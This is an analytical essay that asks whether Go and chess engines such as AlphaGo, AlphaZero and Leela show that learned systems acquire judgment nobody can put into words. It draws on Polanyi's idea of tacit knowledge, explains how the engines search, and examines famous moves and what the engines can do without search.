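# Go and chess engines as evidence that learned systems acquire inarticulable judgment

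## The argument, and how a Go or chess engine learns

Go and chess engines are programs that play the two board games, and the best have long been stronger than any human. The engines discussed here learned to judge positions, mostly by playing against themselves, without a programmer specifying what a good position looks like. Professionals initially thought some of the engines' moves were mistakes, but later considered them brilliant. An engine supports a move with a winning percentage and a line of play, which is less explanation than a student would want from a teacher.

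Some people treat this record as evidence about learned AI systems in general, and about AI research ability in particular. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Go and chess engines show expert judgment: they pick strong moves in positions far too complex to calculate to the end.
2. The engines learned this judgment from games. Nobody told it to them.
3. Nobody can put the judgment into words, the engines' makers included.
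4. So a learned system can acquire expert judgment that nobody can write down.
5. Research judgment, the skill of choosing problems, methods and experiments before the results are known (often called research taste), is judgment of the same kind. So AI systems could acquire it too, by practice.

The argument can go wrong in two places. In premise 3, "nobody can" could mean that nobody has managed it yet or that nobody ever could. Premise 5 depends on research offering the sort of practice a game does, although a game has exact rules and a final result.

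### Knowledge that resists words

The idea behind premise 3 comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist, for example, can ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi's explanation was that we attend to one thing while relying on many others. We attend to the ride while relying on muscular acts, or to a friend's face while relying on details such as the set of the eyes. The knowledge is tacit to the extent that we cannot say what those other things are. Attending to them directly tends to spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

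Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but do not, or cannot, put into words. Unstated knowledge is the kind that someone could write down but nobody has. Inarticulable judgment is reliable judgment that cannot be turned into rules or reasons another person could apply. If research taste is mostly unstated, a patient interviewer could write much of it down and give it to a machine, but if it is inarticulable, it can be learned only through practice.

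Polanyi's own evidence includes cases on both sides of this distinction. In one experiment he cites, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when questioned. Their knowledge was unstated but could be stated, since the experimenters had the list, and some subjects in a similar study worked out the pattern and avoided the shocks on purpose. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. Polanyi called this sort of knowledge "unspecifiable in a stronger sense", but the experimenters could observe the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times. Someone with the right instrument may therefore be able to state knowledge that the person who has it cannot.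 This possibility matters for engines because researchers can measure anything inside a network.

A list of a skill's parts might still not be enough to teach it. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but held that a pupil who has learned every fragment must still find the knack of combining them, which no instruction can do for him. Tsoukas (2002) held that tacit knowledge can never be captured or converted, only displayed in what we do. By contrast, Fenstermacher (2005) argued in *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge* that people's inability to explain what they know does not show that nobody can represent it formally. The engines support Fenstermacher's view on this point, because an engine's judgment is stored in a file of numbers that works just as well when copied to another machine. Whether anyone can turn those numbers into advice is a separate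 question.

Michael Redmond, an American Go professional of the ninth dan, the highest rank, has described how intuition works in human players. *Michael Redmond on Intuition* is a transcript of remarks he made while commentating on the third game of the 2016 match between the engine AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. When he was young, he thought intuition was a god-given inspiration. He later came to see it as a "half-memory", the remains of all the variations a player has studied or played over decades. The feeling about a position arises automatically, and the player can't access the reading and pattern recognition behind it.

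On this account, intuition comes from those variations, which a player once worked through on a board and could have described at the time but can no longer recall. Redmond's description relies on introspection, which can be unreliable, as Polanyi's example of the cyclist with the wrong theory of balance shows. But the description resembles the way DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained its later engines.

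### The two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy stone or connected group captures it and takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Enclosing territory takes fewer stones near the edge, but stones nearer the middle influence a wider area, and players spend much of the opening balancing the two.

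Chess has an 8-by-8 board and six kinds of piece, each with its own way of moving. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot escape, and many games between strong players are draws. *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, by the computer scientist Michael Nielsen, lists the values that beginners learn for the pieces: a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In a sacrifice, a player gives up material, as measured by these values, for something less tangible, such as an exposed enemy king.

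Go has no standard piece values like those in chess. Its players talk about "good shape" and "light" or "heavy" stones. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* reports that they also talk about *aji*, the latent possibilities in a position. Strong players are much better at agreeing on these qualities than at defining them.

No program can search every possible sequence of moves in chess or Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go. A program therefore has to use judgment to narrow the search. It can stop after some number of moves and estimate who is winning, which reduces the depth of the search,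 and it can consider only the promising moves at each step, which reduces the breadth.

### How an engine picks a move

In a learned engine, the judgment comes from neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Given a position, the policy network assigns each legal move a probability, called its prior, before the engine looks ahead. The value network gives a single number for the position, the estimated chance of winning from there. Search looks ahead through possible continuations and compares the positions they lead to. In self-play, the engine plays against itself and learns from who won.

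AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human games. DeepMind took 30 million positions from an online Go server, and for each one the training procedure adjusted the weights to make the human's move slightly more probable. On positions it had not seen before, the network's top choice matched the expert's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier programs. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Nobody rated individual moves, so a good move in a lost game was treated as a bad one, and the method relied on such errors averaging out over many games.

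The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game. Silver and colleagues then had AlphaGo play itself millions of times and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. Training on these made the errors nearly equal, at 0.226 on positions the network had seen and 0.234 on new ones. Self-play on this scale was practical because playing a game of Go takes a computer very little work.

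When it is AlphaGo's turn, the policy network gives every legal move a prior. The search then follows one line of play, at each step taking the move with the best combination of its average result so far and a bonus, which is larger for moves with high priors and shrinks with each visit. When the line reaches a position that the search has not examined, the policy network supplies priors for the moves available there, and the value network estimates who is winning. AlphaGo averages this estimate with the result of a fast, crude game played from that position to the end. The search uses the combined number to update the average of every move on the line, then starts again from the current position. After many such runs, the engine plays the move that it visited most.

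Suppose a routine reply has a prior of 40 percent and a strange-looking one has a prior of 1 percent. Nearly all the early runs go through the routine reply. If they keep returning a winning chance of about 48 percent, the shrinking bonus eventually gives the strange move a few visits, and if those return 55 percent, later visits begin to shift to it. An interview published by the University of Toronto during the Lee Sedol match likewise explains that human-like preferences guide the search at first, and that AlphaGo can override them when it discovers something better. The interview's example is move 37 of the second game, which defied conventional Go wisdom.

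Only part of this process is intuition in Redmond's sense. The search is calculation, and an engine can print the line it examined most. Nobody wrote the priors and value estimates, and nobody can simply read them off, so premises 1 to 3 have to be tested on them.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no learned networks. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attributed its success to a purpose-built chess chip, massive parallel computing, a strong emphasis on extending the search, and a complex evaluation function, among other things. The machine examined some 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function combined more than 8,000 factors. In one that Nielsen describes, Deep Blue valued a rook slightly less when it was stuck behind its own pawn, but reduced the penalty if the pawn could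 move out of the way by capturing something. A person had to think of that rule and write it down. All of Deep Blue's judgment was stated knowledge, so a reader of the code could in principle see why it preferred one position to another.

According to the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, game programmers found early on that writing knowledge down by hand was slow, a problem called the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck", and most settled for simple evaluations and a fast search. This approach lasted in chess, where Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, still evaluated positions by adding up features such as pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. It never worked well in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, says the game is so subtle that no scientist managed to find successful rules of thumb for it.

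AlphaGo dropped the hand-written evaluation. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and against Fan Hui it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It still depended on people, because the policy network that imitated human moves worked better inside the search than the version that self-play had made stronger. Silver and colleagues guessed that humans pick a more varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the network to pick the single best one.

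The next program, AlphaGo Zero, no longer learned from human games. It started from random play with no human data or guidance beyond the rules of Go, and it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It also merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs.

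AlphaZero then dropped most of what was peculiar to Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when somebody rotates or reflects the board, which is false of chess, and it had used search settings tuned to the one game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed both and applied one method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a fresh network for each. After every game of self-play the method adjusts the weights θ so as to reduce the quantity

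l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted from the position. The first term pulls the value estimates towards the actual results. In the second term, p stands for the network's priors and π for the probabilities the search produced by looking ahead, so this term pulls the priors towards the search probabilities. The last term only keeps the weights from growing too large.

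The network learns to predict, without searching, the moves that a long search found. The next search starts from these improved predictions and finds better moves, which are then used to train the network again. AlphaZero's intuition is thus distilled from an enormous number of worked-out variations. Redmond said much the same of his own intuition. The two are alike in how they formed, but this leaves open whether either could be put into words.

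In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It then played 100 match games against Stockfish without losing any, searching 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues found that, during training, AlphaZero independently discovered and frequently played each of the twelve openings most popular with human players. This complicates premise 3, because chess books already contained at least some of what AlphaZero learned without being told.

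### The lesson people drew

For decades, tacit knowledge looked like a barrier to machines. In *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Lowney recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as the explicit instructions a computer needs. The sociologist Harry Collins predicted the same for somewhat different reasons. Polanyi also believed that tacit knowledge separates people from machines. In *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy* (2026), Lowney argues that the success of neural networks nonetheless vindicates Polanyi's account of how knowing works.

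Economists met the same problem when they asked which jobs computers could do. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi had restated his remark as "we can know more than we can tell", and the observation that people perform many tasks whose rules they cannot state became known as Polanyi's paradox. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, used it to explain why computers had not taken over some kinds of work. A programmer must specify every step of a task, and nobody can do that for making a persuasive argument or riding a bicycle.

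The day after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended, McAfee and Brynjolfsson (2016) wrote in *Where Computers Defeat Humans, and Where They Can't* that the program's real breakthrough was its ability to overcome Polanyi's paradox. They argued that systems that learn winning strategies from examples and experience do not rely on human knowledge of the task, so our inability to state that knowledge does not hold them back. This was only half true of that version of AlphaGo, because it had studied a huge library of games between strong players, who could show their knowledge in moves even if they could not explain it. The claim became fully true a year and a half later with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

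Autor (2024) later went further in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, calling AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" and expecting it to support the one-off, high-stakes decisions that doctors and lawyers now make. This is close to premise 5, but with the professions in place of research. His everyday examples, however, are email programs that finish sentences, watches that detect falls and cars that nudge the driver back into lane. Unlike one-off decisions, these are small tasks that recur endlessly, and it is quickly clear whether the machine got them right. Nielsen was enthusiastic about AlphaGo and wondered whether the judgment behind mathematical proofs might come next, but he had already noted that "intuition" is one word for many mental activities, and that success with some does not guarantee success with the others.

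The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati raised a different objection. His column in Communications of the ACM, *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*, accepts that learning from examples was the right approach to recognising faces, where people have no theory to offer, but objects that researchers now use it even where they do have one. He cites work that set a system to learn Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when simple rules govern the puzzle, and compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and insists on inferring them by watching. The practice also creates a safety risk. Kambhampati points out that surgical ink next to harmless moles could mislead a commercially approved melanoma detector. A doctor has little chance to notice or correct such a mistake when she and the system share no explicit concepts.

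AlphaZero is an awkward case for him. People had centuries of explicit knowledge about how to play chess well, and AlphaZero, which used none of it, beat the program that experts had built with it. But AlphaZero could learn this from scratch because it could play as many games as it needed. DeepMind also gave it the complete rules, which are themselves exact, explicit knowledge.

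## Moves that surprised the experts

People who make this argument usually begin with move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, played on 10 March 2016. Three days later, Lee beat the program with a move that became almost as famous. Players have since analyzed both games with stronger engines and found one move sounder than the other.

### Move 37

Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses an enemy stone down towards the edge, so the opponent extends along underneath and collects a strip of territory while the attacker gets a wall facing the centre. The usual target is a stone on the third line, where the strip is only two points deep. Under a stone on the fourth line the strip is three points deep, which players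 had learned to regard as too much to give away. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retelling by the Go teaching site Go Magic, gives the same objection, that the move seemed to grant territory instead of limiting it.

Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English, did a double take. According to Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo*, he called the move very surprising and said, "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move." Other commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee was away from the board for about five minutes after the move, then studied the position for another ten before he replied. Each player had two hours for the game, so he used about an eighth of his time. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes Lee as saying afterwards that he had thought of the program as a machine calculating probabilities until this move convinced him that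 it was creative.

When the match ended, Google announced that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The day after the game, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had looked through AlphaGo's files and found that the move had scored very low on pattern-matching and had been at the edge of the search, which then raised it to first choice. The 1 in 10,000 figure is therefore the prior that AlphaGo's policy network gave the move.

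That network had learned mostly from the games of strong amateurs, so it was estimating what players like them would do. It had no special information about Lee or other top professionals. The figure is also less extraordinary than it sounds. With 36 stones already played, Black had about 325 points to choose from. If the network had given the twenty most natural moves a combined 97 percent probability, the other 305 would have averaged 1 in 10,000 each. On those numbers, move 37 was no stranger than the many other moves that the network expected hardly anybody to play. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) report turned the estimate into a certainty, describing a move that "would never be played by a human player".

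As the game went on, the stone linked distant parts of the board and supported Black's weak groups, according to Go Magic. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the shoulder hit also made two odd earlier choices work. AlphaGo had left out the extension that professionals always play at the bottom of the board, and had then made a forcing move that usually comes much later in the game. Black even ended up with ten points of territory in the area.

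How much the move contributed to the win is less clear. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, still calls it decisive. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he writes that the stone stood just where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves later. But the day after the game, Redmond thought that Lee had had a pretty good chance until the middle game, and that AlphaGo built up its advantage after Lee played a few slack moves. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan professional, blamed mistakes that Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time, according to Google's running log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

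Stronger engines can now check move 37 in a way nobody could in 2016. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzes the game with KataGo, a free Go engine that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. But its estimate of who is winning hardly changes after move 37, and it rates some other moves about as highly. Lee's reply was fine too. Move 37 was therefore a good move that experts had been taught to reject, which is enough to support the argument, though it probably did not decide the game.

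### Move 78

Lee had already lost the match, three games to none, when the fourth game began. By the middle of the game AlphaGo, again playing Black, had a large framework in the centre and led by roughly ten points. Lee then wedged a white stone between black ones, one step diagonally from the centre of the board. The move exposed several weaknesses in Black's position at once, and Lee then saved stones that had looked lost. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

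Michael Redmond called Lee Sedol's move 78 in game four against AlphaGo "really brilliant", and it became known as "God's Touch". Google put the odds of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37 in game two. AlphaGo's search makes few visits to moves with low prior probability, so it had probably examined very little of the play that would follow it.

Opinion of move 78 began to change within a day. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, after reviewing the game carefully, was convinced that the move "didn't actually work". AlphaGo had answered it wrongly. A strong amateur who posted as Solomon made the same case in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion from that month. He argued that Black should have threatened to capture the stone from below, one point away from where AlphaGo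 played. Another contributor noted that An Younggil, a professional commentating on the match, had said he missed this reply while watching. Hassabis wrote during the game that the mistake was move 79, but that AlphaGo's own estimate did not reflect it until around move 87.

Analysis by later engines supports Redmond's second opinion. Go Magic reports that, according to much stronger analysis tools, Black was still winning comfortably after the wedge. Leela Zero, an open-source engine built on the AlphaGo Zero design, gave a similar result in an amateur's test in 2018. Its search never included Lee's move in some five million simulated lines, and when the tester played the move, it made the same wrong reply as AlphaGo. Playing both sides from a few moves later, it still won as Black. The win suggests that Black could still win after the wrong reply, though it is weak evidence because this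 was a small, early version of the engine and it missed the right reply.

Solomon nonetheless thought the wedge was Lee's best choice, since he was losing anyway and this move was the most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. That is a reasonable defence of it as a practical decision. But the two moves, which had the same odds and are both now famous as strokes of genius, were good in different senses. Move 37 was sound against any opponent, while move 78 worked because AlphaGo made a mistake. One cannot see this difference from the 1 in 10,000 figure, which measures how unexpected a move is, or from the result of the game. Experts' first reactions were also a poor guide, since they doubted the sound move and admired the unsound one.

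### Choices that broke taught principles

Move 37 was specific to one position, but some of AlphaGo's other surprises went against general principles that teachers had passed on for generations. Baker and Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo, describe several in *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017), written for DeepMind's website.

One of these moves is an early invasion of the corner. Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges, which leaves room for the opponent to invade underneath it at the 3-3 point. The invader gets the corner territory, and the defender gets a wall that faces the rest of the board. In the textbook sequence, the two sides then settle the corner with further exchanges, mostly on the second line. Teachers had long criticized the invasion as unsuitable for the opening, because a strong wall is worth most when the board is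 still empty.

AlphaGo invaded early and left out the last exchanges of the textbook sequence. This made its corner slightly less secure, but it could still protect the stones by escaping along the side or finishing the sequence later. If the opponent prevented one, AlphaGo could do the other. Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo thus took the territory while giving up only moderate influence. The old objection was correct about the textbook sequence, but players had applied it to the invasion as a whole, when part of the trouble came from exchanges the invader could postpone.

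In one game AlphaGo, as Black, played six stones along the second line on the right side, a sequence that Baker and Fan say most players would have rejected in an instant. A Go proverb holds that there is influence on the fourth line and territory on the third, but only defeat on the second. A row of stones on the second line encloses just one point of territory per stone, and each stone tends to strengthen the opponent's wall above. AlphaGo got four points of territory for its six stones, while White got both strength and influence.

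The reason Baker and Fan give is that the six stones kept White's groups apart. AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from the top and bottom of the board until it had a winning advantage. In another example, AlphaGo did almost the reverse, letting White have three corners while it built influence across the whole board. They conclude that the value of influence depends entirely on context.

A club player can use the explanation of the corner invasion right away, because it amounts to an instruction to invade and leave out the exchanges. This knowledge could be put into words but was unstated until AlphaGo showed it. The explanation of the second-line stones is harder to use because it identifies a benefit without showing how to judge when keeping two groups apart is worth six stones on the second line, and that judgment is most of the skill. A better explanation might still exist, so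 the example does not prove that the judgment is inarticulable.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The chess evidence starts with AlphaZero's first 100 games against another engine, Stockfish, in 2017. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The chess world admired the play but objected to the conditions. Both engines had one minute for each move, although Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into deciding when it should spend more time on a move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had examined, which is very little for such a fast search. The version used was also a year old and had no library of openings. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, criticized the time control and the settings, and said the two programs ran on such different hardware that it was hard to compare them fairly. DeepMind had published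 only ten of the games, all wins for AlphaZero.

Silver and colleagues answered most of this in a fuller paper in *Science* in December 2018. In a new 1,000-game match, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening library, and it won matches that started from common human openings.

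On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. AlphaZero's score of 64 percent in 2017 corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, and its 57 percent in 2018 to about 50. The objections were therefore worth making, since the lead was only half as large in the better-run 2018 match, but AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program. The difference in hardware remained, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use.

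Players were more interested in how AlphaZero won. It would give up a pawn or more so that its pieces could move freely while the opponent's were stuck, and it could go dozens of moves without regaining anything. Older engines usually gave up material only when they could calculate a way to win it back. In one of the ten games from 2017, AlphaZero let Stockfish take a pawn in the opening. Nearly forty moves later, Stockfish's queen was shut in the corner beside its own king. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, and soon almost every move available to Stockfish made its position worse.

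Chess teachers tell beginners to leave the rook's pawns alone in the opening, because moving them brings no piece into play and does nothing for the centre. AlphaZero often advanced one until it stood next to the enemy king's shelter. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied a large number of the games for their book *Game Changer* (2019), and they treat this advance as one of AlphaZero's typical ways of attacking. The advanced pawn takes squares away from the king, even in the endgame, when a king ought to be coming out to help.

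Sadler and Regan looked for patterns that recurred over many games, which is a better method than building a theory on one famous move. Most of what they found had names that chess players had long used, such as activity, initiative and compensation for lost material. AlphaZero seems to have differed in how much it would give up for these things, which is harder to explain in a textbook than the concepts themselves.

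In an editorial that Science printed with the 2018 paper, Garry Kasparov observed that AlphaZero favored active pieces over material and tended to play positions that looked risky and aggressive to him. He was pleased that this dynamic style resembled his own. He also argued that ordinary programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, and that because AlphaZero programs itself, "its style reflects the truth". The match results don't fully support that claim. Stockfish drew 839 of the 1,000 games with a very different style, so there is evidently more than one way to play sound chess. If AlphaZero's style resembled Kasparov's, at least one human already had something like the judgment behind it.

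### Selection and hindsight

These games are good evidence in some respects. Lee was playing for a million dollars in front of a huge audience, the records are public, and anyone can replay them with a free engine stronger than AlphaGo was. Players now know from such checks that move 37 was sound and move 78 was not.

The weakness of this evidence is how people chose the moves. AlphaGo made more than 500 moves in the five games against Lee, and most people have heard of only one. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's play in the first game was "just plainly strong", and he found nothing in it he would call original. An engine can evidently beat a champion without surprising anyone. To learn how far to trust an engine when its move looks wrong, one would have to list every engine move that experts called a mistake at the time and count how many turned out to be good. None of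 the accounts of these games includes such a count.

A famous success can make later errors look profound. Early in the fifth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake, but Google suggested in its match log that it "could have been a creative and effective new move". The commentator Michael Redmond compared it to the error that had lost AlphaGo the fourth game. The British Go Association called AlphaGo's play in that corner a clear mistake, though Redmond estimated that it lost only about five points, and AlphaGo recovered to win.

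Some odd-looking moves also have a mundane explanation. AlphaGo was trained to win regardless of the margin, so it would choose a move with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. When it was ahead, it therefore gave away points that a human would have kept. Commentators mistook one such move, late in the second game against Lee, for a blunder. The training objective explains moves of this sort without any appeal to special intuition.

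The explanations that professionals gave afterwards may not describe how the engine chose its moves. In September 2016 DeepMind published long commentaries on the match by Fan Hui and two leading Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) notes that they included AlphaGo's own assessments made during the games. The commentators could thus see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances at each point, but they had to work out for themselves why a move was good. A strong player can nearly always find some merit in a move that he already knows to have won, and that merit may be real even if it played no part in the engine's choice.

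An explanation invented after the fact should fail when used to predict other moves. If AlphaGo played along the second line to keep White's groups apart, it should not do so in a similar position where White's groups are already connected. Baker and Fan do not report such a test. Their explanation fits the game they describe, but several other explanations might fit it too.

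## How well engines play without search

AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 a prior probability of about 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo played it anyway because of its search. If these engines' strength comes mostly from search, they are weaker evidence for inarticulable judgment than they seem, since a search follows exact rules and leaves a record that people can read. Researchers can test this by switching off a trained engine's search and seeing how well it still plays.

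### How the search shares out its visits

Silver and colleagues call each run of the search a simulation. At every step of a simulation, AlphaGo Zero takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result the search has obtained through this move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and T is the total number of visits to all moves available in that position. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus (everything after the plus sign) relative to the average. A move the search has never visited starts with Q at 0, the value of an even game.

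Suppose the game is even, and every position the search reaches gets an estimate of exactly 0. A natural-looking move has a prior of 0.3, and an odd one, like move 37, has a prior of 0.0001. Q is 0 for both, so only the bonuses differ, and c and √T cancel because they are the same for both moves. That leaves 0.3 / (1 + N) for the natural move and 0.0001 for the odd one. The odd move gets its first visit when 1 + N passes 0.3 / 0.0001, after about 3,000 visits to the natural move. The search also visits the other moves in proportion to their priors, so by then it will have run roughly 10,000 simulations.

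In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. That was too few to reach a move with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, but at the same speed the search would have reached it in under three seconds. In a match with two hours for each player, such a low prior makes the search consider a move later but doesn't rule it out. The number of simulations needed to reach move 37 was probably different, because AlphaGo rescaled its policy network's probabilities before the search used them.

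The value estimates can matter far more than the search time. If the natural move averages +0.1, a winning chance of 55 percent, the odd move's bonus also has to make up that difference, which takes about a million simulations with c set to 1. If the natural move averages −0.1, the search tries the odd move within several hundred simulations, because its starting value of 0 is already better. By this rule, an engine tries strange moves much sooner when its estimates put it behind than when they put it ahead.

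If the first visit to the odd move in the even game returns +0.1, then with c at 1 the odd move's total becomes about ten times the natural move's. Nearly every further simulation goes to the odd move for as long as its average holds up. The engine plays the move with the most visits, so the odd move needs about 3,000 more visits to be chosen. The prior determines how soon the search tries a move, but whether the search continues with that move depends on the value estimates.

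### Engines with the search switched off

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in a tournament against the full engine and earlier versions of AlphaGo. The raw network played whichever move it rated most probable. The other programs had five seconds a move.

| Program | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which used human games and beat top professionals 60–0 online | yes | 4,858 |
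| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | no | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by 2,130 points. By the rating formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full engine, about one in fifty against AlphaGo Lee, and about 37 percent of games against AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors and had beaten a professional 5–0, although with more time per move than it had in this tournament. The raw network therefore plays nearly as well without search as AlphaGo Fan did with five seconds of search per move, which probably puts it close to professional strength.

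The zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary and the search relies on the network at every step, so these figures don't divide the engine's strength into 3,055 points of judgment and 2,130 of calculation. In another test, Silver and colleagues kept AlphaGo Zero's search and changed only the network's design, training every version on the same games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's design with AlphaGo Zero's added about 1,200 points. Part of the gain came from using computing time more efficiently, but the new network also judged positions more accurately, which made the same search much stronger.

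The researchers also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search on professional games, and compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move 54 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero's network predicted the winner more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It had not been trained on any human games, so its judgment of positions carried over to play quite unlike its own.

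Other parts of Go seem to depend more on calculation. In a ladder, one player chases an enemy group in a zigzag that can cross the whole board, threatening capture at every step. Whether the chase succeeds depends on whether a stone stands in its path, perhaps a dozen lines away. Ladders are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A likely reason is that a ladder has to be worked out move by move. A person who knows the idea can do this, but a network has to learn from examples how a distant stone affects a local fight.

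The original AlphaGo's policy networks also did well on their own. Silver and colleagues took the network that had improved through self-play and tested it against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move and held an amateur rank of 2 dan. Without search, the network won 85 percent of the games. The paper equates one amateur rank with about 230 Elo points, so this result puts the network at roughly 3 dan, the level of a strong club player.

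Summaries differ on which network won 11 percent of its games against Pachi. In the AlphaGo paper, it was an earlier network that Chris Maddison and three colleagues described in 2015, which, like AlphaGo's imitation network, had learned only from human games. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) attributes the figure to AlphaGo's imitation network itself, which would mean that self-play raised the result from 11 to 85 percent. But the AlphaGo paper reports that the self-play network beat the imitation network in more than 80 percent of games. If rating differences add up in the usual way, the imitation network would have won about half its games against Pachi, so much of the rise from 11 percent probably came from better imitation of people.

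### Chess networks that play without search

Chess looks like a harder test, because a single overlooked capture can lose the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to estimate the value of each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's replies. The largest networks, with 270 million weights, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the chess website Lichess, a level Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster. Blitz gives each player only a few minutes for the whole game, which handicaps humans more than a program that doesn't search, and Lichess ratings are not on the same scale as official chess ratings. Even so, very few people could play this well at any speed.

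These networks learned from Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, rather than from self-play. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position of 10 million Lichess games, then trained the networks to reproduce its evaluations. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. "Amortized" in the paper's title refers to doing the planning once, before the games, and reusing it at every move.

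The experiment is good evidence that a network can store much of what a short search finds in chess and apply it to new positions. It gives little evidence about whether a system can acquire such judgment through its own experience, because a searching engine supplied all the answers the network learned from.

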